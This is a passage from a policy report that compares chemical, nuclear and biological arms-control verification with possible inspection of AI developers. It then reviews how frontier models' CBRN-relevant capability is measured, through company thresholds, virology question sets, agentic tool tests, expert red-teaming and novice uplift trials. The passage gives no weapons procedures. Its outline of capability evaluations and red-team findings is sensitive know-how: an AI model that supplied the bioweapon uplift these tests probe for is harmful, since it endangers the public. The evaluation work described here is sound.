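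The act also forbids anyone to send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The treaty already requires the host state's agreement for off-site analysis of samples from Schedule 3 sites, so for those sites the act in effect refuses foreign laboratories in advance. A more damaging provision lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. By contrast, the UK government tells British firms that member states cannot refuse an OPCW inspection. If every member claimed the same power as the United States, inspections would depend on each government's willingness to accept them.

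The provision that lets a firm sue the US government for harm caused by an OPCW inspector deserves copying, since it makes up for the inspector's immunity and the OPCW's exemption from liability. The exceptions would matter more for AI than for chemicals, because many of the leading AI developers are in the United States, whose government regards their models as a matter of national security.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

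Nuclear inspectors have to measure more exactly than chemical inspectors, since a few kilograms of the right material could be enough for a bomb. They use the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope U-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235), or 75 kg of U-235 in uranium below that level.

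*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the corresponding deadlines for enrichment plants. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within one month, and of 75 kg in other uranium within a year. The deadline is shorter for material closer to use in a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, explains that these goals determine how often inspectors visit.

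The basic calculation is one that any shopkeeper would recognise:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant begins the year with 1,000 kg of U-235, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,900 kg, it should hold 1,100 kg. If the measured stock is 1,080 kg, 20 kg are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, because uranium sticks inside pipes and every scale has an error. If the gap approaches 75 kg, the IAEA may measure again and check traps and waste. If the gap stays that large, the agency can declare an anomaly and take the matter to its Board of Governors.

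The private operator does most of the counting of its uranium. Inspectors check its books every month or on random visits at short notice, and once a year they verify the whole stock, which can take ten inspectors five working days. They weigh and measure a random sample of the uranium cylinders. Seals on cylinders they have already checked mean they don't have to measure everything again. They can use the operator's instruments only if they can independently confirm the readings.

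Accounting is less effective at large plants. If a plant handled 40,000 kg of U-235 a year with an overall measurement error of 0.2%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, more than a significant quantity. Accounting alone could not then rule out theft or diversion, so the IAEA combines it with cameras, seals and surprise visits.

Accounting for uranium would miss an undeclared factory. States negotiated the Additional Protocol to address this problem after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A state that accepts the protocol declares every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, and trade in specified equipment. It also declares research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, such as the production of centrifuge rotors. The protocol therefore covers engineering firms that would not appear in uranium accounts.

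Inspectors can check these declarations at short notice. They usually get access within two hours if they are already at the site and within 24 hours otherwise. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. Firms can ask for managed access here too. In the preamble to Britain's protocol (UK government, 2024), the parties recall the agency's duty to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

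The IAEA's stronger inspection rules, set out in the Additional Protocol, seem to have worked. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of IAEA verification where the protocol applied, whereas the older system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. However, an undiscovered plant would not appear in this record, and states with something to hide can decline the protocol.

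Most of the European Union's nuclear firms also answer to a second inspectorate, which the European Commission runs under the Euratom Treaty of 1957. Operators send technical descriptions of their facilities and accounts of their nuclear material straight to the Commission, not through their governments. The Commission can also punish a company itself, with penalties ranging from a warning to the withdrawal of its nuclear material. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for breaking the rules.

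Euratom is the best example of an international body supervising private companies directly. But its members had already agreed to share institutions, including a court that could hear appeals from companies. The United States and China share no comparable institutions.

### Inspecting a centrifuge plant without seeing the centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter U-235 from the heavier atoms. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant connects many of them by pipes into a cascade. The design is secret for commercial reasons and because it would help other countries build their own centrifuges. Inspectors worry that the owner of a plant meant for reactor fuel could rearrange the pipes to produce highly enriched uranium.

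In the 1970s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly enriched uranium through a company called Urenco, which had a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were refused entry to the plant and allowed to look only at the outside. He points out that this did not let them assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

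Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used British, German and American government documents to show that disagreement, above all over inspectors' access, had delayed a common approach to safeguards for more than a decade. Even the three Urenco partners could not agree on a position, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors.

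The project that ended the quarrel began in November 1980 and brought the three partners together with the United States, Japan, Australia, and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that after two and a half years of study the participants chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", under which inspectors would enter the cascade halls only a few times a year, without the operator knowing when.

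Durst and colleagues report that inspectors make between 4 and 14 such visits a year and typically enter within two hours of giving notice. They look for unexpected equipment and compare the piping with reference photographs to find changes. The photographs are also sensitive, so they stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority. Inspectors can also measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe walls and take wipe samples. They don't need to see the rotors or bearings, which remain inside their casings.

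Fortunately, the secret is inside the machine, while the evidence of this kind of cheating is in the pipes and the gas that runs through them. The negotiators could therefore solve the problem by giving inspectors access to the evidence but not the secret. The two-hour limit is probably too short for an operator to undo the changes and clean away the traces.

Some compromises remain. National authorities generally forbid cameras in the cascade halls, operators seldom let inspectors take gas samples there, and some countries don't allow visits at night or on holidays. But all six governments committed to the approach, including Britain and the United States, which as nuclear-weapon states had no duty under the NPT to accept it. A centrifuge plant in any of the six countries would therefore face the same kind of inspection.

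### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to sterilise equipment and check welds. These sources could provide material for a radiological weapon, but no treaty inspectors check them. A national regulator licenses the owner, sets security rules and carries out whatever inspections there are. The IAEA's board approved a Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources in 2003. Under the code, states should keep a register of dangerous sources and check buyers before export. Well over a hundred states have said they will follow it, but it is not binding.

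National licensing depends on how well the national regulator checks applicants. In 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, obtained a genuine licence from the federal regulator for a company that existed only on paper. They also applied in Maryland, but withdrew the application when state officials wanted to visit the premises first. A single visit would have exposed the company, which is relevant when assessing AI developers' accounts of how they vet customers for trusted access.

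### What carries over to AI

The general purpose criterion is the treaty rule that applies best to AI. A ban modelled on it could forbid the use of any AI system for CBRN weapons without naming specific models, which would be out of date within months. As with the criterion itself, inspectors would still need something more concrete to look for.

The legal route is not technically difficult. A state that can require a plastics maker to keep records and admit foreign inspectors could require the same of an AI developer, once it had joined a treaty to that effect and passed the law.

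Declarations are harder because they need a threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the most popular candidate, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can calculate this number before it trains a model, just as a chemical firm can calculate tonnage before production.

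A threshold of 200 tonnes of phosgene measures the dangerous substance itself, but a threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures only the computation used to train a model. A small biological model could be more dangerous than a large model that writes advertising. A computation threshold also becomes outdated, while the toxicity of phosgene does not change. Ansari reports that the computation behind the leading models has doubled about every six months. The category of other organic chemicals may be a better precedent, since it requires firms to declare what their plants could produce.

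An inspectorate could visit all ten or so large developers every year, so it would have little reason to choose among them at random. Random selection would help inspectors choose which model version or test records to examine, and which small laboratories to visit when there are too many to visit them all. Five days' notice would be far too long, because a company can replace a model on its servers much faster than it can clean a reactor. The two-hour rule at enrichment plants is closer to what AI inspections would need.

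The Hexapartite solution is the most attractive precedent but the hardest to apply to AI. A model's dangerous abilities are in its weights, which are also what the company most wants to keep secret, so AI has no obvious equivalent of the pipes. The nearest equivalent is probably the model's answers, because testers can question a model without seeing its weights.

Material accounting can't detect the copying of an AI model, because the original stays in place and nothing goes missing. Inspectors could account for computing time instead. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If a company could explain only 19 million of them, inspectors could ask whether it had used the other 2.6 million to train an undeclared model.

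Ansari finds that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have had to rely on figures that companies report themselves. Cloud providers' billing records could help now, but meters built into chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

Chip-hours also don't establish what the finished model can do. Nobody can name the AI equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium, because the help a weapons maker needs depends on their existing knowledge and available laboratory. A chemical inspector can identify a forbidden substance in a sample, but an AI inspector would have test scores whose meaning the company could dispute.

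For that reason, the OPCW's "uncertainty" grade may be more useful for AI than any of its tonnage thresholds. It lets inspectors record that a site has not shown that it complies, without having to prove a violation.

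## Why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has 189 member states and no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Governments spent most of the 1990s trying to create one. Their attempt is a close precedent for AI verification, because they had to decide whether outsiders could inspect a private industry whose most valuable secrets are easy to copy.

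### What the convention prohibits

The parties promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Legality depends on purpose, as it does under the general purpose criterion for chemicals, so the same flask of anthrax bacteria is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. Quantity is a weaker clue than it is for chemicals, because germs multiply. The convention doesn't mention research, so it is unclear when a study becomes forbidden development. A design that exists only on a computer is close to the boundary between the two.

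A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. If somebody reports an attack, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate.

States rely on voluntary annual reports called confidence-building measures, which they have exchanged since 1987. The reports cover subjects such as high-containment laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites figures from the convention's support unit: 113 states had submitted reports, and 74 of them had restricted access to theirs. The other 39 states, about a fifth of the membership, had made their reports public, but no inspector checks them.

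CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of daily reports from the talks in Geneva, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. But the convention failed to restrain one of its founding members.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the ban and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but nobody had the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected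 in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A correct suspicion had therefore gone unresolved for more than a decade. An inspection system that exempted civilian drug makers would have missed Biopreparat, which posed as one.

Access alone did not settle the question either. When American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, including chambers for testing explosive devices. They left much more suspicious, but their hosts denied everything.

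### From expert study to draft protocol

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts whether verification was scientifically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as surveying scientific publications or studying satellite images. Others required visiting a site to interview staff, audit records, identify key equipment and take samples. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations could increase confidence that states were complying.

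Negotiations on a binding protocol began in January 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages that would have created an international organisation with inspectors. States would declare their defence programmes, their highest-containment laboratories, their vaccine plants and certain work with listed germs. Inspectors would visit a random selection of declared sites and could request another visit if a declaration was unclear. If one state accused another of a violation, the organisation could investigate a suspect facility, or an outbreak that looked like the result of an attack.

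Several governments, including those of Britain, Australia and Brazil, had meanwhile held trial visits, some of them at commercial vaccine and drug plants. They generally reported that managed access let the hosts answer the visitors' questions without giving up commercial secrets. The visits were useful evidence that some inspection of private industry was possible, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts had volunteered and had nothing to hide.

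### What the drug companies feared

A sample taken by an inspector may expose a biotechnology company's trade secrets, whereas a sample of phosgene from a chemical plant reveals nothing of commercial value to a competitor. A biotechnology company might spend years breeding a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a few living cells on a swab could be enough to grow it elsewhere. Companies also tend to keep their growing conditions secret instead of patenting them, so they would have little legal protection after a leak. AI developers have the same problem with a model's weights.

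PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade association, opposed routine visits and would accept an investigation only where there was serious evidence of a violation. Drug companies also worried that news of weapons inspectors visiting a vaccine factory could frighten customers, even if the inspectors found nothing. The American chemical industry, by contrast, had helped shape the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for the convention's approval.

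Russian officials' visits to Pfizer plants in America in 1994 reportedly hardened their opposition. One plant was a former army factory built to make biological weapons during the Second World War. The visits took place under a 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States that was meant to settle doubts about Russia's programme, but they exposed Pfizer to suspicion.

These fears were reasonable, but they did not rule out inspections. Drug companies already admit government inspectors to check the quality of their medicines, and those that want to sell abroad may admit foreign inspectors too. They accept this because regulators have long experience in keeping secrets and because they get a licence to sell in return, whereas the protocol offered them no comparable reward.

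### Could inspectors have told medicine from weapons?

Another objection, which would apply even if no company had any secrets, is that inspectors could see a site's equipment and research without learning what they were for. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and workers can sterilise it within hours. Scientists who develop a defence against a germ have to handle it, and they may test how it spreads through the air. Worse, a clean report might give other states false confidence.

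The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, relied heavily on this argument when he rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. He told the other delegations that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Defenders of the protocol, including Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, replied that the risk of exposure would discourage cheating, so inspectors did not have to prove what a fermenter was for. A cheating state would have to keep its declarations, records, equipment and staff interviews consistent with one another, and any mismatch could lead to more questions. They also pointed out that the host would control access during routine visits, which protected companies, and that the United States had pressed for weaker visits before complaining that they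 were weak.

The best evidence comes from Iraq, where UN inspectors had far stronger powers after the 1991 Gulf War than the protocol would have provided. Iraq told them that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors could not disprove this from the equipment, but they found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow microbes, and could not account for much of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

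The Iraqi case supports the defenders' view that inspection can work, since ordinary trade records disproved a cover story that was consistent with the machinery. But it also supports the sceptics' concern about the burden of inspection, because the inspectors needed four years and extraordinary powers that few states would grant without having lost a war.

### Why the protocol failed

Industry mainly influenced what the protocol contained. Its opposition helped to make routine visits rarer and less intrusive, which made it easier for the United States to argue against the text. But commercial secrecy alone does not explain why the United States rejected the protocol, because European drug companies had raised similar objections and their governments still supported visits.

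Military secrecy probably mattered more. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed several secret American defence projects, including a small germ factory that officials had built from commercial equipment to find out how easily a terrorist could do the same and whether anyone would notice. The government said the work was defensive and legal. The protocol's declarations and visits might have drawn attention to such projects, and other states might have disagreed. The Bush administration also doubted the value of arms control treaties in general.

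The administration's technical argument was serious and could be defended in public, but it does not explain why the United States refused to keep negotiating. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

The protocol might have failed anyway, because adoption needed consensus and China, Iran and several other states still objected to the text, especially over export controls.

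### The talks since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate covered seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and allowed it to consider legally binding measures. The decision also left the 1994 mandate for the failed protocol formally intact. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said the decision broke a 21-year deadlock.

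The BWC Working Group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. That October, its chairman circulated the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which recommended another working group solely on verification. The new group would study mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and ways to investigate accusations, while protecting intellectual property. The draft also encouraged states to hold practice inspections with industry. States had already discussed most of these subjects in the 1990s.

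By the end of the December 2025 session, the delegates had agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events. They extended the talks into 2026. In February, CBW Events reported "a clear consensus" that the next review conference should create the verification group. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text in formal or informal meetings.

That figure overstates how close the delegates are to agreement. They accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document, so one dispute can undo all of it. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification section, although a later compromise settled most of that section. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export controls remained deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological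 technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales.

The United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026) schedules the group's last meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026. The convention's members are due to meet from 14 to 16 December and choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Even if states approve the verification group, the October 2025 draft would have it report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner.

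The convention's support unit currently has four staff members, about as many as the OPCW might send to one factory. The draft would raise the number to seven.

### The American proposal for AI-based verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised most people who follow the treaty, because the United States had been reluctant about verification for two decades. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical post on the specialist blog The Trench, notes that no concept paper followed.

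American officials gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for the event, lists "What exactly is AI?" among the discussion questions. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He called for new thinking on verification but did not describe how an AI system would carry it out.

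In March 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) still described ideas for using AI in verification as "largely untested" and found that nobody had yet used AI tools to support the convention's reporting. The United States has specified a set of possible uses, but no data sources, operator, standard of evidence or procedure for disputed results.

More modest versions are plausible. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial in which software would compare states' reports with public information such as purchases, budgets and scientific papers. The software might flag a busy laboratory that had suddenly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review the result, and governments could then ask the state for an explanation.

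Such a system would examine open countries most closely, because they publish the most. It would need information that most states withhold, and it could not enter a building to check a suspicion. Biopreparat did civilian work too, so the system would have found plenty of innocent material about it. Governments may also object to a system that one country or company controls, particularly if its judgments are hard to explain.

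The proposal would make AI developers possible suppliers of verification software. It would not subject their own models to verification.

### No biological mandate to extend to AI companies

No treaty body has the authority to receive and check an AI developer's biological test results, even if the developer wants to submit them. The OPCW covers toxins such as ricin, because they are also chemicals, but not bacteria or viruses. The UN Secretary-General's experts investigate alleged attacks, so they would arrive after the harm was done. The Biological Weapons Convention's four officials help governments with meetings and paperwork.

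National law still applies to companies. The convention requires each state to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, reinforces that duty. A government could rely on these obligations when it regulates an AI developer. But each government decides for itself what the obligations require, and no inspector checks whether it has done enough.

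Waiting for the proposed verification group would mean waiting until the 2030s, when today's models will be long obsolete. Governments could start practice inspections much sooner, because they need no new treaty to hold them with willing companies. To be more informative than the trials of the 1990s, these inspections should test whether inspectors can find something the host has deliberately hidden. For example, an AI developer could leave one model or one bad test result out of its declaration without telling the inspectors.

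## How a model's weapons-relevant capability is measured

A plastics maker can weigh its phosgene to find out whether it must be declared, but an AI developer would have to declare what its model can do. That requires a capability threshold and a way to test whether a model has reached it. So far, developers have written the thresholds themselves, and they run or commission many of the tests.

### The companies' thresholds

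| Company and version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | CB-2: significant help with novel weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices with basic relevant training to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without a human | Chemical and biological |
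| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN uplift level 1: help for actors with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None | All four CBRN types |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar, since both concern a person with some technical training who wants to make a known weapon. But OpenAI asks what a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and this baseline matters more each year. A new model might add little to the free models already in circulation but a great deal to what a person could find in 2021.

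Google DeepMind bases its threshold on expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to cause harm as well as how much the model would help them. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. A model that helped with radiological weapons could cross only Google's, because OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks but sets no threshold for them.

None of these definitions gives a number for how much help is too much, so the AI company decides what counts as "significant" or "meaningful". A plastics maker, by contrast, has to declare its phosgene production if it exceeds 30 tonnes a year.

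In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4 under an earlier version of CB-1. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did so partly because its own trials had found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level below its threshold.

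The companies took these precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains. This judgment depends on the company's evidence as much as on the model, so two developers with equally capable models could report different results because one tested more thoroughly.

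CB-2 assessments focus on how much a model helps experts. In 2026, Anthropic tested this for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those who used the model scored 0.64 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Despite this large gain, no plan was fully workable, and Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

### Question sets

Question sets are the cheapest tests, and developers can run them on every new model. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The test-taker must select every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing yields a very low score.

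TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas and that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, which the Hindustan Times compares to the scores of teams of the best human virologists.

The human score probably understates virologists' ability. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, whereas in a lab a virologist can ask a colleague about a failed experiment and try again the next day.

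A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one, because a model that knows less than a specialist can hardly replace one. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, companies relied on this reasoning to help rule out danger until their models outperformed the experts on most biology tests. A high score does not show whether a person could use the knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accordingly describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and notes that it excludes explicitly hazardous material.

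Scores are also hard to compare because sources describe different versions of the same test. The Hindustan Times says the VCT has 322 questions. The Beam report puts the number at 279 and covers only the 107 that don't need images. A company that declared "55% on the VCT" would have to say which version it had used.

### Giving the model tools

Newer tests let a model do longer tasks by itself. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could operate specialised protein design tools, which could let an untrained person use those tools through a model. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to achieve a perfect score at least once on every task that required it to carry out work, but it succeeded only 30% of the time on two of those tasks.

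Whether a 30% success rate is reassuring depends on how many attempts the user can make. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. However, the user also has to recognise which attempt worked, which a novice may be unable to do.

Models acting alone can also do better in reality than in a simulation. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three trials in a real laboratory worked, a higher success rate than in the simulated version, probably because the model received error messages in the laboratory trials and kept correcting the instructions until they ran.

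AI systems still have difficulty choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested them on 20 such decisions taken from real laboratory records. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. When given a one-sentence hint, the systems often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. The test is small and comes from Gamow Labs, a start-up with an interest in the subject, but the models it tested are much more recent than those in most of the other studies.

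### Questioning by experts

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how useful the answers would be. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays several accounts that specialists gave to the New York Times. Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

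Red-teaming can't settle that disagreement. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, and a specialist is well placed to recognise it. But Relman already knows what to ask and can spot a mistake, and his test had no comparison group working from a library. An outside body would also find the results hard to check, because the most alarming transcripts shouldn't be published.

### Novices at a computer

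To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who don't. Zhang and colleagues did this with 57 participants who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific training and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. They typically did one longer task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

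AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, with accuracy rising about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, and the latter score was higher than the virologists'. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower than experts on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI, probably because the novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers.

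The benefit disappeared on one long virology task, where participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Everyone had been given the paper the task was based on. This suggests that much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information, although a missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected this result.

The study establishes a large uplift in answering difficult questions and completing computer tasks. Nobody in it touched a pipette.

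### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest test of whether help from AI carries over to physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

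The five tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The result looks like a clear failure for AI, but with so few successes, chance could hide a real difference. The size of the groups shows how large that difference could be:

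*difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = −1.38 percentage points*

*standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 0.0381, or 3.81 points*

*95% interval = −1.38 ± 1.96 × 3.81 = −8.8 to +6.1 points*

This formula is rough for small counts. Newcombe's method, which suits them better, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points.

A gain of six points would take the success rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI doubles the share of novices who finish. It also could not rule out that AI makes them less likely to finish, perhaps by misleading them. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

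The trial ruled out the effects people had expected, which were well outside the interval. Surveyed specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would raise completion from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points, and the organisers had planned for a gain of more than 21 points.

Results on individual tasks were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison. It is still the best available estimate of uplift in a laboratory, and it is compatible with AI either lowering the success rate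 or more than doubling it.

The trial left out several parts of a real project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants also did each task separately and never carried one project from beginning to end. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped pay for the work, but the funders had no authority over its design.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

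Many people took the low completion rates as evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery and argues that if the hard part is physical work, AI can add little, at least for now. Even measuring liquids with a pipette can take a student more than 50 attempts.

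Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the trial's transcripts, and their findings complicate this explanation. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting lab work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right pieces. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from poor lab technique.

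But many participants had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that, according to the participants' notebooks, 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with the 21% that the original figures implied. The 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the others might have done worse even with good advice. Still, about half of the 60 were bound to fail however good their lab work was.

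*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) says that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. By its estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience.

The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the organisers expected. But so many participants failed the pipetting test at first that the organisers introduced an easier pass mark on the second day. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it could show them what to do with their hands.

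### Is uplift modest, or are the tests late?

The case for modest uplift rests mainly on Active Site's trial, which is the strongest evidence about real laboratory work. A METR staff member helped run the trial, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. An attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) lists obtaining the materials, building and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it.

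The opposing argument is that the trial tested old models with inexperienced users. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and handle badly written questions better. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. They were also novices, and a trained biologist who lacked one particular skill might gain more from the same model. No trial on this scale has tested such people in a laboratory.

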